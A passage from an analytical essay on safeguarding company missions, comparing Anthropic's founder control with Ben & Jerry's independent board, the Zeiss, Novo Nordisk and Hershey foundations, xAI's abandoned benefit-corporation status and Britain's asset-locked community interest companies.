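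The two complaints are compatible, because much of the power that investors lost went to the founders. In a draft that Reuters saw, the company justifies trusting the founders by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have a better claim than most, having left OpenAI together and stayed together for more than five years. But this justification rests on their character, and the case for disinterested trustees was that people outside the company should not have to rely on that.

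Investors sometimes push for safety. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had raised those concerns at its annual meetings for years, and the company had resisted them. Founders who can outvote all other shareholders can ignore such warnings as well as demands for faster releases.

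The structure did not deter investors. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and sold about 980 million at $83. But buyers did not necessarily approve of the structure. They might have paid more for shares that carried real influence, or they may expect the founders to keep Anthropic profitable because their own fortunes depend on it, which is the incentive the trust was meant to offset.

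## Ben &amp; Jerry's: an independent board with no stake in profit

Fried and Reiter base their complaint about Anthropic largely on the history of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board that it could neither appoint nor dismiss. According to Fried and Reiter, this was the first time that profit-seeking owners had let self-appointed people override them for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit, and the only two later examples are OpenAI and Anthropic.

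### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in 1978 and kept control through unequal voting shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever paid $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*, and agreed to protect the company's social mission in order to close the deal.

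Vermont law lets the shareholders of a small, closely held corporation restrict its board's powers by agreement. As the sole shareholder, Unilever kept every power that the merger documents did not give to the board.

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two board members |
| Finance and operations | Unilever, through the chief executive |
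| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" and worked with the chief executive |
| Use of the brand name | The chief executive, but the board could block uses it reasonably judged to damage the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board divided up the money, which Unilever guaranteed for at least ten years |
| Choice of independent directors | The independent directors themselves |

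Nine of the board's eleven seats were for independent directors, and Unilever filled the other two. The independent directors could outvote Unilever's appointees as long as most of the nine seats were filled. But they had no staff to carry out their decisions, because every employee answered to the chief executive.

The documents listed eleven priorities for the social mission, including sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. The mission could evolve as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against any breach, but a dispute arose much later over who could seek one on the company's behalf.

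For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept the factory open. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not.

### What the directors could gain

Unilever owned all the stock, so the independent directors had no shares in Ben & Jerry's and could not profit from its dividends or growth. Even a director who bought Unilever shares would have gained little from the success of such a small subsidiary.

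The directors received fees, and in 2022 they alleged in court that Unilever was refusing to pay those fees. A company that can stop paying its directors has leverage over them. It would have been safer to set aside several years of fees with an outside bank.

Board members could also gain personally from the company's charitable giving. By 2025 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was receiving about $5 million a year from the company. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the board from 2018, was also a trustee of the foundation and ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that the foundation supported. *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Magnum, the company's present owner, alleged in a court filing on 4 September 2026 that she channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to the institute and appointed friends to the board. Mittal's lawyer called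 the claims part of a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights.

Whether or not the allegation is true, it shows a gap in the illustrative clause above. The clause's 10% ownership test cannot cover a nonprofit, because nobody owns one. The clause should therefore also cover any organisation that pays, or is run by, a trustee, a director or one of their relatives.

### The decision on sales in the occupied territories

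Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a licence since the late 1980s to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and in the territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the board around 2014 to end sales in the territories. In July 2020 the board told management to plan for ending sales in Israeli settlements.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values, and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also said it would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. The disagreement mattered because Israeli law prevents a company from refusing to sell in particular places,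 so, according to Fried and Reiter, Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel altogether.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund sold shares worth $111 million. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever stock, urged the company's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

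Zinger sued for breach of contract. In June 2022, six months before his licence was due to end, Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the business in Israel and the territories. The settlement let him run it permanently under Hebrew and Arabic names but did not give him the English trademarks.

### The lawsuits against Unilever

In July 2022 the independent directors sued Unilever in Ben & Jerry's name, claiming that the transfer to Zinger breached the merger agreement. The two sides settled that December, before any court decided the claim. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million in two instalments to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two commitments totalled at least $25 million.

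They soon led to new disputes. Mittal chose two organisations that supported boycotting Israel, and Unilever rejected them. An arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the rejection was reasonable. Unilever also rejected her next two choices, and in November the directors sued again. They claimed that Unilever had withheld money it owed under the settlement and had blocked four attempts to post about Israel on social media. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the foundation, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit.

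Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake in Magnum, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Greenfield had resigned in protest that September, after 47 years.

### How Magnum replaced the board

During the separation, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. Mittal and two colleagues immediately became ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the other independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, only the parent company's two appointees were left.

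Under the 2000 terms, an independent director could be removed only at the request of most of the others. Magnum replied that the directors had become "ineligible", so it had not removed them. If that is right, the board's protection was much weaker than it looked, because an owner could force directors out by changing the qualifications for the job.

The directors challenged the changes in their existing lawsuit, and the foundation joined it in March. On 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the merger agreement gave neither the directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and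 sue in their own names over the missed settlement payments.

On this reading, Ben & Jerry's itself holds the right to enforce much of the agreement, and Magnum chooses the company's chief executive. Ben & Jerry's is unlikely to sue its own parent, so no one can effectively enforce many of the promises meant to bind the parent.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. The new directors' experience includes civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*. They may defend the mission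 sincerely, but they know that Magnum changed the rules against its last critics.

The foundation had warned in July that its operations were at risk without new money. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In October the founders were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum said that it was not for sale, and Cohen conceded that he could only build public pressure (Reuters, *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*).

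### The argument that guardians answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter worry that disinterested boards will defy investors, whereas other critics usually expect such boards to give in. Fried and Reiter call disinterested, self-appointed directors "mission guardians" and describe them as "agents without principals", because nobody outside the group can replace them. These directors lose no money if the company's value falls and gain nothing by achieving the mission. A guardian can therefore keep her seat after taking a stand that costs investors money and fails to achieve its aim.

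Fried and Reiter think this happened at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever and its shareholders suffered, and the ice cream that the directors wanted to stop selling in the territories can now be sold there indefinitely. They call this combination "double trouble".

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The dismissal put the whole company at risk, partly for the sake of safety, yet leading safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have occurred if people with money at stake had chosen the directors.

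In their view, OpenAI could repeat the experience because the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and control the company. They think the danger is low for now but will grow as new directors join. Unilever could hardly have guessed in 2000 that its subsidiary's board would one day fight it over the West Bank. Anthropic is safer for investors, they think, because its trustees may weigh profit alongside the mission and a large enough majority of stockholders can override them.

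Fried and Reiter favor that override as the remedy for investors. It would work mainly as a threat, since guardians who know they can be removed would probably avoid decisions that nearly all investors consider unreasonable. Requiring a supermajority protects guardians from dismissal over an ordinary disagreement. If the threshold were 80%, for example, holders of just over 20% of the votes could keep them in office.

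Fried and Reiter expect that investors with the power to remove the guardians would not use it when humanity is truly in danger, either because they would share the guardians' concern or because they would fear public criticism and government intervention. They accept that this power would also weaken the guardians, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off if investors could remove OpenAI's guardians.

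### What one case can prove

The evidence for this argument is thin. Fried and Reiter find only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where investors had no agreed power to remove the guardians, and OpenAI inherited the arrangement from its origins as a nonprofit. OpenAI's directors also said they dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the real motives are uncertain. Ben & Jerry's went two decades without an open break. One public failure shows that such a board can go badly wrong, but it is almost no evidence of how often that happens. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which is a reason to read the paper's account of them with some care.

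The claim about investors' losses is weaker still. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but also that it published disappointing results then. Unilever was worth about $150 billion and its value fell by up to 6%, or $9 billion. The Business Insider article they cite for the fall appeared on 22 July, three days after the announcement, and its headline attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. The boycott may have contributed, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

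Pension funds' sales are also a poor measure of the damage. New York's holding was about 0.07% of Unilever, and another investor bought the shares, so the company did not lose $111 million. Jope announced his retirement in September 2022, but Reuters' headline at the time linked it to a failed deal with the drugmaker GSK and to Peltz's arrival. Unilever did suffer serious harm, including several lawsuits, years of bad publicity and the $25 million in settlement promises, but it did not add up to billions.

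Fried and Reiter are more convincing about the mission, since Zinger clearly ended up with stronger rights than before. The directors' defenders can still blame Unilever for that. If the transfer broke the merger agreement, the mission failed because the directors had too little power to stop the transfer. The settlement left undecided whether it did break the agreement.

It is also unclear whether the directors exceeded their authority. Fried and Reiter argue that the company's historical mission did not extend to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They note that its articles call the mission "nonpartisan" and that Ben & Jerry's agreed in 2000 to help Unilever sell ice cream in Israel. But the same articles, which they quote, also commit the company to eliminating injustices in "international communities". Each side can cite the text, which named no one to settle the question quickly.

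Finally, the directors were less secure than the argument assumes. Magnum cleared the board of independent directors within about two months. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of this is contested, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as though the directors could not be removed. But if the courts uphold the new bylaws, the owner could have removed the directors all along without a supermajority.

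### Who should be able to remove a guardian

The main objection to the proposed remedy is that it returns the final decision to people who profit from it. In the earlier example, a six-month delay that lowered the chance of a disaster by two percentage points was well worth the cost for the world, but would leave the company's shareholders $30 billion worse off on average. The shareholders would therefore have a financial reason to remove guardians who ordered such a delay, even though those guardians would be doing what the company appointed them to do.

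Fried and Reiter's side can reasonably reply that a pension fund that owns part of nearly every large company would bear some of the damage a disaster did elsewhere, so it might accept a delay that a single-company investor would refuse. Employees and founders who believe in the mission can also vote against removal. Guardians whom nobody can remove may also be wrong about safety. If they drive out a company's most careful researchers, the public has no more power to correct them than investors do.

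But the people who correct a guardian don't need a financial stake. In 2024 an arbitrator rejected Mittal's choice of charities without anyone having to dismiss her. A company could extend that approach by letting investors complain to an independent panel, which could overturn a decision outside the guardians' written authority and remove a guardian who repeatedly exceeded it. Fixed terms would also help. A nine-year limit is reasonable, and it would have caused little controversy if the parties had written it into the 2000 agreement instead of leaving Magnum to impose it on directors who were suing its former parent.

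Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) likewise concludes that companies should define who has authority, how disputes escalate and how directors are held accountable. Such a panel could not protect investors from a foolish decision that was within the guardians' authority, so investors would probably pay less for their shares. An AI company's investors and guardians would also both want the power to choose the panel's members.

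## Foundations that own companies: Zeiss, Novo Nordisk and Hershey

In Germany and Denmark, people with no shares of their own have controlled some large companies for more than a century. The founders gave these companies to foundations, which are legal persons with no shareholders or members. Unlike a purpose trust, a foundation owns the shares itself and needs no trustee to hold them. Its board members often choose their own successors. Economists call a foundation that controls a business an industrial foundation.

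Foundation ownership does not by itself prevent private gain. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* distinguishes charitable foundations, such as the one that controls the brewer Carlsberg, from family foundations, which support the founder's relatives. A family foundation could pass a company's dividends to heirs who also sit on its board, so the founder's charter matters more than the legal form.

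### Ernst Abbe's statute

Ernst Abbe was a physicist whose calculations turned Carl Zeiss's workshop in Jena into a leading maker of microscopes. He became Zeiss's partner in 1875 and later wanted to give his shares to the local university, but the law prevented it. In 1889 he instead created a foundation, the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, named after Zeiss, who had died the year before. By 1904 it was giving the university more money than the state did, according to the foundation's own timeline.

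Abbe's statute of 1896 governed the foundation and served as the constitution of its companies. A revised version took effect in January 1906, a year after his death, and appears in Abbe (1906), *Vorträge, Reden und Schriften sozialpolitischen und verwandten Inhalts*. It limited the salary of every official, including the top managers, to ten times the average earnings of the firms' experienced workers. Abbe's lecture on working hours in the same volume, *Die volkswirtschaftliche Bedeutung der Verkürzung des industriellen Arbeitstages*, includes wage figures for 233 pieceworkers, who earned an average of about 1,570 marks in the year to April 1901. If that average was typical of all the workers used to set the limit, no manager's salary could exceed about 15,700 marks.

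A second rule stopped the firms from paying the maximum to all their senior officials. The mean salary of officials who earned at least twice the workers' average could not exceed four times that average. The firms could therefore pay one manager the maximum if, for example, three others earned only twice the workers' average. The firms could also pay everyone except the managers a share of profits, set as a uniform percentage of wages.

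A manager's salary thus did not rise with profits, and he could raise his cap by ten marks only by raising the average worker's earnings by one. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, the statute lowered d, the value of a dollar of the company's surplus to its controller. The one gap was that the cap excluded payments for inventions and other exceptional services. The managers decided who deserved those payments, and no court could review their decision.

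### War, division and reform

After the Nazis took power in 1933, a committed party supporter became the foundation's commissioner, and the rule that the firms must tolerate employees of any origin, religion or party was removed from the statute. Company managers and some private citizens, including Abbe's daughter Grete Unrein, fought the changes. The dispute led to a lawsuit against Thuringia's interior minister, but the old statute was restored only in November 1945, after the regime had fallen.

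By then American troops had occupied Jena and left, taking 122 key employees and many documents. Soviet forces dismantled nearly all of the remaining plant, and in 1948 the authorities in the east expropriated both companies, Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. Meanwhile, the employees in the west had started building a factory in Oberkochen, and the foundation obtained a new legal seat nearby. A second foundation with the same name continued in Jena. From 1954 the two sides sued each other over the Zeiss name, until a 1971 agreement let each use it in its own political bloc. They reunited after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

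No statute could have kept the factories from an occupying army. The foundation recovered because its engineers took their knowledge west and a West German ministry recognised its new seat. During the years of rebuilding, the companies' executive boards ended up in charge of the foundation that was supposed to supervise them. They were well placed to keep that power, but in 1959 they handed it to the education ministry of Baden-Württemberg, as the statute required.

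The next serious dispute came around 2000, when the foundation's governing bodies and the employees' representatives disagreed about how far the statute could be changed. The case reached the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, which held that the statute could be adapted to new conditions within the limits it set for its own amendment. Until 2004 the foundation ran Zeiss and Schott directly, and each business guaranteed the other's debts. That year they became separate stock companies, with the foundation as their only shareholder.

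The foundation has kept its ownership for more than a century, but it no longer has Abbe's cap, its most distinctive limit on private gain. The English text published by Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2021) requires only that an executive's pay bear "a reasonable relationship" to her duties, her performance and the company's position. That is close to the ordinary standard for a German company, and a generous supervisory board could use it to justify almost any salary.

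### The present Zeiss statute

Two state ministers now head the foundation, one from Baden-Württemberg and one from Thuringia. They appoint a three-member Shareholder Council, which votes the foundation's shares. Neither body may normally sell those shares. If one of the companies is in danger of collapse, the foundation can sell, but only if both ministers and all three council members agree. The money then goes to the endangered company or, if the foundation sells all its shares in that company, to the other one. If the foundation closes, three towns and three universities divide its assets equally. These terms form an asset lock that leaves the people in control nothing to gain from a sale.

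The statute also limits how much the companies pay the foundation. A company whose own capital makes up more than 40% of its net assets must pay between 5% and 14% of its annual profit, which guarantees the foundation some income while that company is profitable. A company with a ratio of 20% or less pays nothing, so the foundation cannot fund its grants by taking money from a company that is short of capital.

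The Zeiss foundation handles fees more carefully than Patagonia or Anthropic does. Each minister and two of the three council members receive the average fixed fee of an ordinary member of the two companies' supervisory boards. Those two council members may not sit on the supervisory boards. The council's chairman must, but his fees from the companies reduce what the foundation pays him, so he is not paid twice. A small circularity remains, because German shareholders set supervisory fees and the council votes the foundation's shares, so its members can influence the figure on which their own fees depend.

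Enforcement is the most unusual part. The ministers may amend the statute only if changed conditions make a provision unworkable or plainly contrary to Abbe's intentions, and the state's supervisory authority must approve. The current statute (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024) then gives any employee or executive of the two companies, and Abbe's descendants in Germany down to the third generation, twelve months to ask a court to cancel the amendment. They cannot claim damages. No vote can change these rights or the foundation's purposes, but the ban on selling shares is not absolutely protected.

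Thousands of people can therefore defend the statute without owning a share, whereas at Ben & Jerry's even the directors could not enforce most of the merger agreement. But this right covers only amendments, so an employee could not use it to challenge the chief executive's pay as unreasonable. Employees are also more likely to sue over their own working conditions than over grants to universities.

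### Novo Nordisk

Zeiss has no outside shareholders, so it is a limited model for a company that needs a lot of investors' money. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, is a closer model. Outside investors own most of its shares, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls it through a wholly owned company, Novo Holdings. At the end of 2025, Novo Holdings had 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to its *Annual Results 2025*.

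The gap comes from two classes of share. According to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, an A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which do not trade on any exchange, and some B shares. The table scales the company down to 100 shares and gives each B share one vote.

| Holder | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Holdings, A shares | 24 | 240 |
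| Novo Holdings, B shares | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone else, B shares | 72 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 316 |

Novo Holdings casts 244 of the 316 votes in Novo Nordisk, or about 77%. It could sell all its B shares and still cast 76%. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares. They also require the foundation to keep control of Novonesis, a listed maker of enzymes and microbes, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Investors have accepted this for decades, which suggests that a permanent lack of control does not by itself deter them from investing in a profitable company.

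Control and money are less separate at Novo than in Millbrook's arrangement. In 2025, Novo Holdings received DKK 15.4 billion from the companies it controls, roughly three-quarters of its total income and returns. BioSpace reported that its assets fell by 34%, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price collapsed. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, like the OpenAI Foundation, can give away less when its company loses value. The foundation's directors do not personally receive its dividends, but the share structure does not stop them from buying B shares for themselves.

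### The replacement of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025

The foundation used its power twice in 2025. When Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, it cited recent market difficulties, the fall in its share price and "the wish from the Novo Nordisk Foundation". The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer.

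In October the company's chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave as well, which left only five directors. An outside observer told Fortune (2025) that he could not remember such a large change at once in nearly twenty years, especially at a company this size. On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen as chairman and Cees de Jong as his deputy (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

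The board and the foundation described their dispute differently. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* includes Lund's statement that the board had proposed adding a few people with new skills and otherwise preserving continuity. He said the foundation wanted a more extensive change. The directors gave way because the foundation had the votes. Sørensen said the new board would support the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, and his restructuring. BioSpace described the foundation as pressing for more aggressive changes to revive the company.

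The foundation may have stepped in as a patient owner after managers let a strong company fall behind, or it may have acted like any large investor that had lost a great deal of money. The two are hard to tell apart because one of the foundation's two purposes under its articles is to provide a stable basis for the companies' business and research, so commercial recovery counts as part of its mission.

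The episode is evidence against the worry that disinterested owners will be too passive to remove failing managers. Both of the foundation's decisions also held, whereas the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 was reversed. But the foundation wanted the company's value to recover, as other shareholders presumably did too. A better comparison would be a foundation that held back a profitable drug on safety grounds against the wishes of the company's staff and investors.

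Sørensen's new position also weakened the separation between owner and company. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings to Lars Green, another member of the foundation's board, but continued to chair the foundation. If the restructuring fails, the foundation will have to judge its own chairman's performance as chairman of the company. Novo Holdings said the foundation had proposed him for a limited period only, which should reduce the problem if he leaves on time.

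### Research on survival and performance

The economists' worry that controllers without a stake will be careless applies strongly to these companies, because no rival can buy them and replace poor managers. Yet earlier studies mostly found that foundation-owned companies matched or slightly outperformed others on profitability, growth and share returns. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States. It concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable, but only with good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

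Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has done much of this research. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen and colleagues (2018) find that foundation-owned companies tend to survive longer, carry less debt and change management less often. They consider foundations well suited to the study of long-term ownership because a foundation's rules often commit it to keeping the company. Lower debt may help explain the longer survival, since a company that owes little can get through several bad years.

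Survival is hard to interpret, however. If researchers count a takeover as the end of a company, a rule against selling lengthens the company's recorded life however well or badly it is run. Slow turnover among managers is also ambiguous, because it could reflect patience or a board that tolerates mediocrity.

The larger problem is selection, because founders decide which companies to give away, and a founder with a fragile business rarely builds a permanent institution around it. Suppose there are 100 companies, of which 50 are sturdy, with an 80% chance of lasting forty years, and 50 are fragile, with a 20% chance. Founders give 25 of the sturdy companies to foundations, and about 20 survive, a rate of 80%. Of the other 75 companies, about 20 sturdy and 10 fragile ones survive, a rate of 40%. Foundation-owned companies appear twice as likely to last, even though ownership had no effect.

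A closer comparison group helps somewhat. The research Sasin describes covers listed companies in which a foundation is the controlling owner with more than 20%, and compares them with family-owned and investor-owned companies. Families also tend to keep their shares for a long time, but they have their own money at stake, so if foundation-owned companies differ from family-owned ones, patience alone is a less likely explanation. The research leaves out companies like Carl Zeiss AG, which a foundation owns outright, and it still cannot show what the same company would have done under another owner.

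A study of the same three groups in 28 countries compared companies' ESG scores, which rate them on environmental, social and governance matters. Foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than the others while remaining financially competitive, according to *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, an IE University article by one of the researchers. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but ESG scores partly reward companies for publishing policies, and founders who choose a foundation may already have built more conscientious companies. Research that followed the same companies before and after their founders gave them to foundations, as Gupta and colleagues followed nursing homes before and after a buyout, would be more convincing.

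Even with these doubts, the evidence suggests that owners without a personal stake don't usually ruin a business, though there is weaker evidence that they improve one. Most of the evidence also comes from established companies that, unlike most AI developers, had money of their own.

### Hershey

Milton Hershey, an American chocolate maker, set up a trust in the early 1900s that supports a school for children from poor families. In 2016 the trust had assets of $12 billion, including a 30% stake in the Hershey company, and controlled 81% of the company's votes (DuVall 2016, *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*). This split between ownership and votes is close to Novo Nordisk's. The trustees don't own the trust's shares, so they cannot keep the dividends or the proceeds of a sale.

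In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company and diversify, because having so much of the school's money in one business was risky. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale and the plan collapsed. The sale might well have served the pupils, who are the trust's beneficiaries, but it threatened jobs in the town that Hershey had built. The attorney general, an elected official with good reason to care about those jobs, preserved the trust's control of the company, though arguably more for the town's sake than for the school's.

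Directors' fees caused the next problem. The trustees act through the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also run the school. Under a 2013 settlement with the attorney general, each director received $30,000 a year, plus extra for chairing the board or a committee. Each also received $4,500 for every daily board session longer than four hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2013). A director who attended twelve such sessions would earn $84,000, of which $54,000 would depend on how often and how long the board chose to meet.

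Directors could also collect fees from more than one part of the Hershey organisation. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former chairman of the charity, had held paid seats on three boards. He had earlier served two terms as Pennsylvania's attorney general, whose office supervises the trust. The settlement put some limits on multiple paid seats, and the board emphasised that the attorney general's office had found no wrongdoing.

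Three years later the attorney general's office was investigating again, partly because it doubted that the trust had complied with the first settlement, according to JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement*. Critics had also objected to the directors' pay and travel expenses. A new agreement in July 2016 limited directors to ten years in office and $110,000 a year in pay, and required three of them to leave by the end of December (Fortune, *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG*, 2016). Two more had to leave in 2017. The trust must also give the attorney general 30 days' notice before it elects a director, and must disclose any relationship between the candidate and current directors, according to FOX43 (2016). A director seeking a paid seat at the group's entertainment and resorts company must give the same notice.

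The new sum is not small. Under the 2013 scale, an ordinary director would have had to attend about 18 long meetings to earn $110,000. But a fixed amount removes the reward for calling more meetings, and it was negotiated with an outsider, roughly as the illustrative clause above requires. That clause should also adopt the Zeiss rule and count everything a covered person receives from the company, its owner and their affiliates as part of one fee. Otherwise a trustee with a modest salary could multiply it by joining more boards.

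If the trust pays ten directors $110,000 each, the total is $1.1 million a year, less than 0.01% of its assets. The risk is that directors might put keeping their positions ahead of the charity's interests. A director who serves the full ten years receives $1.1 million, and control of the chocolate company can bring other paid seats that a sale would end. Unlike a controller with shares, who can gain by selling when the price is high, a director paid in fees has a reason to stay even when a sale would be better for the charity. Hershey turned down a $23 billion takeover offer shortly before the 2016 agreement. That decision may have been right, but an outsider could not rule out that the paid seats had influenced it.

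None of this proves theft. Two investigations into a possible breach of the trust's conflict-of-interest policy had cleared the trustees, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*. Kathleen Kane, the attorney general responsible for enforcement, could not practise law when her office announced the 2016 agreement, because she was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it. She was later convicted and resigned. Because the office is permanent, her staff could conclude the agreement without her, but by then the trustees had been setting one another's terms for years.

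## Legal forms with and without an asset lock

A founder who gives a company to a foundation or a trust has to write most of the lock herself, and a gap in her document can last for decades, as Hershey's did. A legislature can instead write the terms into a type of company that anyone may register. Britain has done this, and Germany is considering it. The American equivalent, the public benefit corporation (PBC), has no asset lock and protects a company's mission only weakly.

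### xAI and the public benefit corporation

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took benefit status and later dropped it, and almost nobody noticed. Nevada's business register dates the company's formation to 9 March 2023 (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation, a form closely related to the Delaware PBC that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that the company's stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and that Nevada law requires a yearly outside assessment and a public report. Experts later said that xAI had never published such a report.

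xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a PBC on 5 May 2025, and Musk's lawyer described it as one in the OpenAI case that month. The public found out later in 2025, after the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology uncovered the filings and CNBC reported on them.

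Delaware would not have made the change much harder. Until 2020, its statute required holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve dropping PBC status. An amendment that year removed this threshold, so a board proposal now needs only a majority of the outstanding voting stock, unless the charter requires more. A founder with 55% of the votes, who once needed support from holders of about another 12%, can now carry the stockholder vote alone. The company must file the charter amendment with the state but does not have to announce it. Delaware's reporting rule is also weaker than Nevada's, because a PBC only has to send its stockholders a statement every two years.

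Stockholders who think the directors have neglected the public benefit also need to own 2% of the stock between them to sue, which is $2 billion of stock in a private company worth $100 billion. Even then, they would probably win no damages. Since 2020, if a director has no conflict of interest, her failure to balance the interests properly has not by itself counted as bad faith or a breach of her duty of loyalty. Most charters excuse directors from paying damages for less serious failings.

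The statute does not limit what the people in control may earn. If Millbrook were a PBC and Ana still owned all of it, she could take the whole $1 million profit every year, grant herself a bonus, or accept the rival's $20 million after considering the villages' interests. The form also permits mergers between companies controlled by the same person. Musk's xAI merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which he also controlled, some months after xAI dropped its benefit status. Keeping that status would not have prevented the merger. Stockholders can challenge such a deal as unfair to them, but they can do so in any corporation, and a fair price would defeat the challenge.

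### Britain's community interest company

Britain created the community interest company, or CIC, in 2005 for businesses that serve a community, such as a local bus service or a youth club. It is an ordinary limited company with a statutory asset lock. A CIC may transfer property below market value only to another asset-locked body, such as a charity, or for the community's benefit. Its members cannot vote to remove the lock. They can convert the CIC into a charity, which is stricter, but not into an ordinary company.

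A CIC with private shareholders can still pay them up to 35% of its distributable profits as dividends. Suppose Millbrook were a British CIC, with the same figures in pounds. Out of £1 million of profit, Ana could receive at most £350,000. The other £650,000 would stay in the company, and she could never take it out.

The lock has a larger effect on a sale. If the rival bought the factory and the patents for £20 million, the money would go to Millbrook and remain locked. If Millbrook then closed, it would first pay its creditors and return what Ana had paid for her shares, perhaps £10,000. The rest would go to an asset-locked body named in its articles or chosen by the regulator. Ana could instead sell her shares, but the buyer would get only the right to capped dividends. At the rival's price of twenty times annual earnings, that right is worth £7 million. Ana still has a reason to sell,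 though a weaker one, and Millbrook would remain a CIC under its new owner.

The limit on directors' pay is looser than the dividend cap. A CIC may pay its directors a reasonable amount and must disclose the sum each year, but the law sets no maximum. If Ana paid herself £400,000 for running Millbrook, someone would have to judge whether that was reasonable. The dividend cap would not affect her salary, because the company deducts salaries before it calculates its profit.

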